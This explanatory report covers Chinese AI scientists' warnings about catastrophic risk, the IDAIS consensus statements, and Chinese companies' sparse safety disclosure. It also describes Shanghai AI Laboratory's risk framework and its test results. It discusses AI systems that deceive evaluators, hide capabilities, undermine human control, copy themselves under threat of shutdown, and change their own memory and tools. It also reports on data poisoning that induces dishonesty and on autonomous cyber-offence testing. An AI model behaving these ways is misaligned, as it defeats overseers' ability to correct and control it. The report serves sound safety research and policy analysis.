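# Chinese Scientists' Warnings about Catastrophic AI Risk and the Safety Practice of Chinese AI Companies

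## The scientists, the companies and what counts as safety practice

Since 2023 a group of prominent Chinese computer scientists and policy advisers has warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or comparable harm, if people misuse it or cannot control it. China also has some of the world's most capable AI developers, which until late 2026 published very little about how they guard against such a catastrophe. In July 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science), told a conference in Shanghai that humanity had found a way to create a far more powerful species. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, in a speech that Singer, Elmgren and Guest quote in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis examined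 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by 15 September and found published safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

The companies have done a little more on safety since that count. Moonshot, one of the nine, announced safety measures in October 2026, and DeepSeek, the best known of them abroad, published a summary of a risk policy on 3 December.

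### The scientists

Yao gave up a tenured professorship at Princeton for Tsinghua University in Beijing. He was still head of its College of AI on 28 August 2026, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI 천재들의 사령탑이 신입생에게 내린 세 가지 덕목*, a Korean report on that day's ceremony for new graduate students. President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Yao is linked to industry through his students. Singer and colleagues describe the Yao Class, the undergraduate programme named after him, as a feeder of leading Chinese AI start-ups. He is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and foreign scientists issue joint statements.

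Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior executive at Baidu, the search firm now among the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count, and by January 2024 had become director of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). He has also served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

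Of the three, Xue Lan works closest to government. He is a policy scholar who leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues' profile of him lists academic and advisory posts but no company post.

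All three co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other colleagues, and *Science* published it in May 2024. The paper's worst case is an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. In this literature, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system.

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University and head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told a forum in July 2026 that the risk of AI causing human extinction has always existed, according to the Chinese news report *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (观察者网, 2026). Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, previously spent more than a decade at IBM and led AI at the retailer JD.com. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate.

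Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three scientists including Zhou, discusses how far foreign readers should trust such public statements. Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some may comment on AI safety mainly to look farsighted. But they can speak with considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. Most of the remarks in the essay also come from Chinese-language speeches and platforms with little or no foreign audience, so they are unlikely to be a show for outsiders. Yao's case is somewhat different because he often speaks at international events, though he gave his starkest warning in Shanghai. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, also judge the circle around Yao and Xue to be genuinely concerned.

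### Three kinds of organisation

The warnings and the models mostly come from different Chinese organisations with different funders. A gap between what the scientists say and what the companies do is therefore not usually a case of one actor contradicting itself.

Yao, Zhang and Xue work in universities and policy institutes, including Tsinghua, a public university. Singer and colleagues explain that university presidents in China are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. In return, academics are a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership. Yao and Xue used that channel to help build CnAISDA, the network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Public money for safety research was scarce at the start of 2024. Sixth Tone cited an assessment by Concordia AI, a Beijing social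 enterprise that works on AI safety, that the state had not yet made a major investment in the field. Fu Jie, a researcher in Hong Kong, told the magazine that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not find funding, especially from industry. These institutions produce papers, advice and graduates. Their professors can publish warnings without the consent of AI developers, who can ignore them.

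State-backed laboratories form a third group alongside the universities and companies. The two main ones are Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit founded in 2018 that built some of China's first large language models. Readers can tell only roughly from the term "state-backed" who funds a laboratory, and cannot tell how large its budget is or whether its director or an official above him makes the final decision on a release. State backing also doesn't guarantee safety work. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, yet Logogram finds that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, while Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai is among the most active in the country. By 2025 the Shanghai laboratory had published its own risk framework, but none of the Chinese companies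 that had signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The laboratory's framework is not evidence of safety practice at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Commercial developers are the companies that train large models and sell or release them. Their money comes from parent businesses, founders and investors. DeepSeek started in 2023 as a side project of founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, while Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and MiniMax raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. Management decides what to release and when, but a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it can legally launch it in China.

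Many of these companies also publish open weights. The weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, and once anyone can download them, the developer can no longer restrict their use or withdraw the model. Other developers can build on them, as many Chinese laboratories did with Meta's models in their early days, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. People with worse intentions can also modify them to remove the refusals that a company trained into the model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The official release was taken down, but copies still circulate.

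### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In AI, it can refer to human control over the technology, to cybersecurity, or to "content security", which means keeping forbidden material out of a system's answers. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, told Sixth Tone that the intended sense is sometimes unclear in policy documents and industry papers.

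The CAC has used the word in both senses. In March 2025 it released standards that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 listed risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and censorship, examined sample questions written with the help of a body involved in drafting the standards. One tests whether a model treats the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat to national unity. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, a Zhipu model replied that no such process existed, which is the safe answer by the logic of the sample questions.

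The other sense appears in a framework that the government released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. According to NDTV's *Explained*, its drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. A third version, released on 14 September 2026, added the risk that models deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. A company must meet the content standards to launch a service legally, but on SemiAnalysis's reading, the framework imposes no requirements based on how capable a model is.

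A company can truthfully say it has a large *anquan* team even if that team never checks whether the company's model could help someone make a pathogen. The team may instead filter training data, write and update the question bank, label AI-generated content and report incidents. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), an American safety ranking, commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as content labelling and incident reporting. But the index also found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

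The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, and Ding thinks the first can support the second. His example is the registry in which companies have had to record their algorithms since 2022, which the state could one day use to oversee far more advanced systems. A team that already tests its own model with thousands of adversarial questions has some of the skills needed to test for weapons knowledge, though it would still have to run those tests.

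### Four questions for each company

Four questions help to separate work on catastrophic risk from the rest of *anquan*, and they apply to every company in the same form:

1. Has it published a frontier safety framework?
2. Does it run dangerous-capability tests and report them?
3. Does it have named staff or a body with power over release?
4. Has it ever changed or held back a release for safety?

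A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, at what level it must act, and what it will then do. Setting the level is the hard part, and it often involves a red line, which is a level of capability or risk that a developer or a group of scientists says must not be crossed. Without a limit of this kind and a stated response to it, a framework is only a general promise to be careful. According to the Chinese technology news report *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, published by IT之家, DeepSeek's December policy requires a red-line analysis for any model that matches or exceeds the global frontier. The model's weights stay unpublished unless the company can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the line.

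Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or can act outside human control. They differ from content tests, which check whether an answer is permissible. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what companies had reported by July of that year. It listed more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, a model from the American company Anthropic. These included a trial of how much the model helps people acquire a bioweapon, long virology tasks, and a test of whether it could help someone evade DNA order screening. The biology and chemistry entry for DeepSeek's R1 was "None".

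The third question is included because a worrying test result changes nothing unless someone has the authority to act on it. DeepSeek's policy requires explicit approval before the company releases a model in the policy's middle class, one that matches the strongest open-weight models but falls short of the global frontier. IT之家's account does not identify who gives that approval. The fourth question asks about actual delays. A delay is stronger evidence than any document because the company gives something up, but it is also the hardest evidence to observe from outside. Companies postpone models for many reasons and rarely explain them, so a "no" often means only that nobody has reported a case.

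The answer to the second question is similarly uncertain. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model and left out general statements that a company had tested for safety. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), it cautioned that finding no result does not prove that no test took place. The same article reports that DeepSeek, in a general document about its models, claims to run safety evaluations and adversarial tests and to be developing internal systems for managing risk. Transformer sharply criticised DeepSeek for releasing its V3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests before deployment, but conceded that the company might have run tests and not published them. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trains AI agents at a Chinese laboratory describes taking some cues on safety from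 METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

Companies can have ordinary reasons for keeping such work private. Ding told Sixth Tone that people in industry may worry that discussing safety will reveal something about their company's capabilities. Chinese rules have not required companies to publish the work either. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

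Still, an unpublished test is less useful than a published one, even if the company ran it well. It may inform the company's own decision, but university scientists and people about to download the model's weights cannot check it. A general claim to have tested, with no model named and no result given, helps them only slightly more. Publication also has limits. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that even the companies that disclose the most, mainly American ones, gave too little attention to important categories of risk, and that their outside evaluators were not truly independent.

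## What Yao, Zhang and Xue have asked of AI developers

Most of what the three scientists have asked of AI developers appears in five joint statements from IDAIS meetings held between October 2023 and April 2026. Yao and Zhang founded the series with two foreign colleagues, and Xue joined at the second meeting. Yao signed all five statements. The requests changed a good deal. In 2023 the signatories asked for a fixed share of research budgets and a way to switch dangerous systems off. By 2026 they were asking for specific safeguards, including one for developers who publish open weights.

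### A third of the budget and five red lines

Yao and Zhang convened the first dialogue with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre, lists 19 signatories, who do not include Xue.

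The group warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. It also warned that even systems that worked as intended could weaken existing institutions. The signatories concluded in the English text that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese text uses "will" (将) instead of "may", so readers in China did not get a milder warning.

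The Ditchley signatories addressed most of their requests to governments. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of the leading developers. They also wanted governments to define red lines and be able to force the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, including all its copies. They asked developers to satisfy regulators, before deployment and also during training for the most advanced models, that their systems will not cross the red lines, and to commit at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) spending to safety.

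The shutdown request is hard to reconcile with open weights, which a developer cannot recall after release. The signatories still seem to have considered open models, since they wanted registration to also cover open-source copies and derivatives.

The one-third figure also appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which all three co-wrote. Sixth Tone reported in January 2024 that Yao and Xue had backed a global call for the same share in November 2023. Xue had therefore endorsed the budget request before he signed any IDAIS statement.

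All three signed in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five limits:

- Replication and improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
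- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

The line on deception protects the rest, because a test for weapons knowledge is worth little if the model can hide its abilities.

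The signatories did not quantify "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". A company that wanted to comply would have to define in its own frontier safety framework how much help with a weapon counts as substantial. The signatories acknowledged that the necessary methods were missing and asked for them to be ready before any system came near one of the limits. They said developers should be responsible for showing that their systems stay within the limits, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

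They also repeated the call for developers and government funders to spend a third of their R&D budgets on safety. Their new requests to governments were tougher than those from Ditchley. They asked states to register large training runs as well as models, and to make a country's access to global markets depend on whether its domestic rules pass an international audit.

### Safety cases and evidence of deception

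In Venice in September 2024, the group described in more detail what proof from a developer would look like. Yao and Xue signed the statement. Zhang attended, but the records conflict on whether he signed. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* omits him from the signatories, while another IDAIS page and the news site Futurism include him.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mainly calls for a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write them. The signatories proposed requiring a safety case only for models above early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be approaching a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. A state could require independent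 experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model further or deployed it.

The Venice group thought tests alone were too coarse to guarantee safety. They wanted outside auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records, and monitoring to continue after release. For the most advanced systems, they also wanted the safety case to discuss incentives and accountability inside the company, which is close to asking who has the power to stop a release.

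In Venice, the signatories dropped the fixed budget share and instead proposed global funds for independent safety and verification research, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI R&D. The change may have made sense for researchers who needed funding from outside the companies they were checking, but it also removed the only number that outsiders could have compared with a company's safety spending.

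The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. An institute that Yao heads was one of the hosts, and all three men signed its statement. The signatories wrote that some AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter report on that month's events in Shanghai, points out that earlier statements had mostly described such risks as future ones.

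The signatories wanted developers to provide safety assurance, including rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and monitoring before and after deployment. They asked governments for red lines that other countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards.

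Afterwards, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and executives from Chinese technology companies, according to IDAIS. They had also met officials and chief executives in Beijing the year before.

### The London requests of April 2026

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text from the fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London. Yao and Zhang signed it, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Neither announcement mentions Xue, so it is unclear whether he signed.

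This time the group was mainly worried about people misusing AI. It expected groups or individuals with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and it thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. It expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. The signatories wrote that in two years leading systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. By mid-2025 such systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The group mentioned loss of control, the central fear in Shanghai nine months earlier, only in a closing warning about broader risks.

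The London requests to developers are the most practical of the series. The group asked companies and governments to jointly set levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary commitments alone. It asked developers to give vetted defenders early access to new models, so that the defenders can repair weaknesses before wider release, and to use strong access controls, such as identity checks, for the models most capable of cyberattacks. It also recommended several layers of protection against biological misuse, including training models to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers, which are automatic filters for misuse.

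Many of these controls work only while the developer itself runs the model. The signatories therefore asked developers of open-weight models to filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They called this one of the few measures available for open weights, and conceded that it would not remain effective for long on its own. They also considered delays particularly important for open-weight models.

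Of all the requests since 2023, this group applies most directly to the Chinese companies, because so many of them publish their weights. A company could filter its data without waiting for a regulator, but it would need to know which data to remove, and the signatories wanted more research on how well filtering works at full scale.

### Eight requests to developers

Across the five statements, the requests that developers could carry out themselves come to eight, once repeats are merged.

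| Request to developers | Meeting |
|---|---|
| Spend a third of AI R&D on safety | Ditchley, Beijing |
| Test models and show that they stay within set limits | All five |
| Monitor models or their use after release | Venice, Shanghai, London |
| Delay release at a dangerous level of cyber capability | London |
| Give vetted defenders early access | London |
| Control who can use the most dangerous capabilities | London |
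| Filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data | London |
| Strengthen refusals and the detection of misuse | London |

Governments received at least a dozen requests, including registering models, protecting power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. About five more requests concern research: building international networks, turning red lines into tests, finding ways to verify developers' claims, designing safer systems, and improving safeguards for open weights. The totals depend on how finely the texts are divided, but governments received many more requests than developers on any reasonable count.

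The signatories wanted states to make audits and disclosure compulsory, so these belong with the requests to governments. A company could still hire an auditor or disclose its risk assessments before any law required it.

At Ditchley, the signatories asked developers to give risk assessments and risk-management policies to the relevant authorities. A company could have met that request without disclosing anything to the public. The Venice group went further by asking for safety cases that would convince the scientific community, which presumably requires making them available to scientists outside the company.

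### A third, a fifth or a tenth

Zhang has proposed two different figures for safety spending. At the end of October 2023, he and the other Ditchley signatories asked developers to spend a third of their R&D budgets on safety. Sixth Tone reported that in late November he called for 10% of capital to go to safety.

The two percentages have different bases, so the second figure isn't necessarily a retreat. Ten per cent of capital equals a third of R&D at a company that puts 30% of its capital into AI R&D. The Ditchley request is more demanding than Zhang's own figure when R&D takes a larger share of capital than that, and less demanding when it takes a smaller share. "Capital" is also the vaguer term, because it could include money for chips and buildings or only what investors have put in. Zhang may simply have chosen a number that he thought companies would accept.

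Lee Kai-Fu made a third proposal on the same occasion, that at least a fifth of researchers should work on safety. Lee is a former president of Google China and had launched his own AI start-up, 01.AI, that July. A headcount is easier to check than a budget, but it leaves out computing power, so a company could assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and give them very little time on its chips.

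Unlike Yao, Zhang and Xue, who could only ask companies to change their budgets, Lee was running a developer when he made the proposal and could have started with his own staff. Sixth Tone presented him as a clear example of industry leaders beginning to take safety seriously, and noted that he had previously concentrated on deepfakes and bias. It did not report how many researchers 01.AI employed or how many of them worked on safety.

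Lee also took part in the Beijing meetings of March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement of that dialogue, names him among the chief executives to whom the scientists presented their red lines, but he is not on IDAIS's list of signatories. His proposal and his presence in Beijing are evidence of what he thought in those months, but they do not establish that 01.AI adopted the one-fifth share. Checking that would require the company's staffing figures.

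### Where the three differ

The scientists' individual remarks are a better guide to what each of them worries about than joint statements, which are compromises among dozens of people. There are few such remarks, and other people have usually selected them for a purpose. For instance, MIRI, an American research institute, compiled the memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI.

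Yao fears the AI systems themselves, and he says so more starkly than Zhang or Xue. A year after telling his Shanghai audience that humanity could be eliminated, he warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." MIRI takes the remark from the *South China Morning Post*, where he also called for attention to "existential risks". The Shanghai dialogue addressed deception a month later. Yao has also endorsed warnings about misuse, including the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

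Zhang tends to describe AI as a dangerous technology that needs investment in safety. In 2023 he compared it with nuclear technology and said that humankind, given the choice, might have done best never to discover uranium and radium. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes the remark in a collection of statements from both countries. At Ditchley, Zhang called it crucial for governments and AI companies to "invest heavily" in safety research and engineering. The same idea is behind his 10% proposal. In the available record, he is less specific than Yao about how a catastrophe would happen.

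Xue's remarks are mostly about institutions. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he described the existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI as "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". On the same panel, Zeng Yi said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. MIRI counts Xue, along with Yao and Zeng, among scientists who have voiced concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the remark it quotes from him is about weak coordination. Xue seems to accept the danger, since he signed the Beijing statement, which warns of existential risks within our lifetimes, but he describes it less dramatically than others do.

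Yao, Zhang and Xue were still working together in 2026, when *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) listed them as members of its steering committee. The report followed an international scientific exchange on AI safety that May. The committee also included Zhou Bowen and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of mainly American developers, but no one from a Chinese commercial developer.

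### Company signatories and the wider field

A few people from Chinese AI companies have signed IDAIS statements. They included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed in Shanghai. IDAIS's signatory lists for the four meetings up to 2025 include nobody identified as affiliated with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Tencent.

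Zhang Peng's signature is the most significant of these because he ran the company. By signing the Beijing text, he called on developers to spend a third of their AI R&D budget on safety and to prove that their systems will not cross the red lines. But the text sets no deadline and does not require a signatory's employer to report on its progress, so an executive could sign it without committing his company to anything an outsider could check.

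Tian Tian, who signed in both Beijing and Shanghai, heads RealAI, which sells AI security technology. He has a commercial reason to want more spending on safety, so his support is less surprising than Zhang Peng's.

It is harder to say how many Chinese researchers share these views, because people who attend a meeting about extreme risks and sign its statement are not a cross-section of the field, and the Chinese signatories are mostly senior. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that the way China's AI community discussed safety had changed significantly over the previous two years. Before that, it had been unclear for most of a five-year period whether Chinese scientists shared the concern about extreme risks.

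Wasil and Durgin attribute worries about existential risk to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars, but their method could not measure that group's size or influence. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk", selected statements that acknowledged extreme dangers, and deliberately left aside the debate over how likely those dangers are. They describe the collection as illustrative. It does show that the concern extends beyond the IDAIS circle. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist in Guangzhou, warned in 2020 about systems that might harm people to protect themselves.

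Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned in a July 2025 speech that AI in charge of its own training could exceed what humans can predict and control. According to Concordia AI, he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced systems.

Other senior scientists also see danger in AI but have had different priorities. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China and chief scientist at RealAI, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. Logogram reports that he dismissed the idea of people using AI to make weapons at that time and was more worried about deepfake fraud. Huang Tiejun signed the Beijing red lines and a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later argued for building defences faster instead of slowing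 development.

By early 2024, the concern had not yet changed much of researchers' daily work. Sixth Tone found that safety research in China still dealt mainly with existing models, much as it did in the United States and Europe. Fu Jie, the Hong Kong researcher who had struggled to find funding, said that awareness among his Chinese colleagues had grown noticeably over the previous year. He thought they still needed some assurance that working on safety would not hold back their careers.

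## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and tests

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets limits on dangerous capabilities and sets out what developers should do when a model nears or crosses one. The laboratory tested 18 models against those limits and published the results the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Version 2.0 of the framework came out in July 2026. That November, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), a team from Concordia AI and the commercial developer Z.ai, adapted the framework for open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

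The laboratory is a state-backed institute, so it probably depends less on selling models than a company does. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has appeared at some of the same events as scientists behind the IDAIS statements. He and Zhang Ya-Qin both took part in a safety forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai in July 2024 (Concordia AI, 2024). Zhou and Xue Lan both featured at the 2026 forum, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

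### The AI-45° law

Zhou's "law" can be pictured as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. If both improve at the same rate, progress follows a 45-degree line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) allows some deviation within a defined range, but argues that AI is actually far below the line because safety has lagged far behind capability. The paper places the five red lines from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in the lower right of the graph, where systems are very capable but not very safe.

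Capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle is hard to take literally. A developer could plot its own record at 45 degrees by choosing convenient scales. The law is more useful as a statement of priorities, and a company could not use it alone to decide whether to release a particular model.

The law also doesn't require anyone to slow down, since a developer can return to the line by improving safety faster. The laboratory trained a model to show that this need not reduce capability. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes first raising the general ability of an already strong model, then training it for safety and ability together, using a set of verifiers to guide the training. The paper concludes that the two can improve side by side. That is some evidence that the law is technically feasible, though a company with a launch date might still prefer to use the computing power for capability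 alone.

### Risk areas, thresholds and zones

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* groups risks by their source. According to the laboratory's web page for the framework, misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when the technology fits badly with existing institutions. Loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. It includes the more familiar case in which a system actively works against people, and one in which people gradually give up oversight.

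The laboratory tests seven areas within these groups. Five match the Beijing red lines, with one each for cyberattacks, deception and weapons, and two for the line against systems that copy or improve themselves. The red line against power seeking has no area of its own. The laboratory added the other two areas, persuasion and collusion between AI agents to commit fraud.

The framework has six steps. The developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, decides which zone it belongs in, reduces the risk, and assigns responsibility for the whole process.

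Setting thresholds is the step that the Beijing signatories left open when they did not define words such as "substantially". The laboratory and Concordia AI start from an outcome that nobody should accept, which is the red line, and work back to concrete scenarios that could lead to it. These scenarios are the yellow lines, and they serve as early warnings. An assessor describes each scenario in three parts:

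- Deployment environment: where the model operates, and under what oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could set off the harm.
- Enabling capability: what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

Assessors pay particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether an attack can succeed. Because a model's zone depends on all three parts, it can change even if the model stays the same. For example, a chatbot that is acceptable as a monitored service may be unacceptable as a download, because the environment is different and more people can misuse it.

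A developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely but must keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. According to Tse and colleagues, the measures for this zone in version 2.0 include checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how customers deploy it. For a red-zone model, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

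Version 2.0 also covers the developer's internal risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability, which affect who has power over a release. But the assessment still depends heavily on who makes it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all the dimensions together instead of setting a separate pass mark for each, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones.

### Cyber offence from scenario to decision

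Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's test report in February under the same title. They describe two ways a model could contribute to a cyberattack. In the first, which they call uplift, a person carries out the attack and the model supplies skills the person lacks. In the second, autonomy, the model carries out the whole attack, from scouting the target to the final step. Autonomy is worrying mainly because one person could run many attacks at once.

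The researchers tested uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge requires a particular skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The models worked in an isolated system with hacking tools. They quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they rarely found their own errors and changed their approach.

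To test autonomy, Liu and colleagues use PACEbench, a set of realistic computer environments that a model must attack without human help. They added 17 complex scenarios for the 2026 report and expanded the benchmark to 32 environments. They also tested a defence in which an attacking side and a defending side take turns on the same system, and found that it improved the success rate of vulnerability repairs.

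The last step is to decide whether a model can be released and with what safeguards. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab found that none of its 18 models had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Based on that risk alone, a developer following the framework could have released any of them with only continued monitoring. If a model had crossed the line, the developer would have had to strengthen its safeguards and control who could use it.

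A decision like this goes out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues tested models available by 31 January 2026, including GLM-4.7 from Z.ai. By August Z.ai was giving outsiders access to GLM-5.3 only in stages, citing the danger of misuse.

### Results for 31 models

Eight of the 18 models in the 2025 report came from Chinese companies, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. Some were close to the best foreign models tested. DeepSeek's R1 scored 50.3 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, while the top scorer, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 61.2.

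The 2026 report covers 13 models, eight of them from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. It includes no DeepSeek models. Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven risk areas.

| Risk area | Zones in July 2025 | New work in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model over the yellow line | More complex attack scenarios |
| Biology and chemistry | Most models possibly yellow | None |
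| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer models, and a defence against persuasion |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of flawed training data |
| Uncontrolled AI R&D | No model over the yellow line | Agents that change their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of shutdown |
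| Collusion | No zone assigned | None |

No model crossed a red line in 2025. The models in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The laboratory noticed that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models, the opposite of what the AI-45° law calls for.

The result for biology and chemistry is the least settled. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to say more. It had tested the models for knowledge of hazardous facts, refusal to share them, and ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. A model can do well on all of these tests without enabling its user to make a pathogen, which also takes materials and practical skill.

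Biology was one of two areas that Liu and colleagues did not update, so the biology results in these two reports come from models available by July 2025. These results may be out of date, because the London signatories described rapid progress in AI's ability to troubleshoot protocols, one of the skills the laboratory had measured.

Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas, which is a risk for any company that trains models on data it has not fully checked. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only a little. Explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection when agents accumulated memories and built their own tools. The team was less worried about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where interaction did not seem to make the agents less safe.

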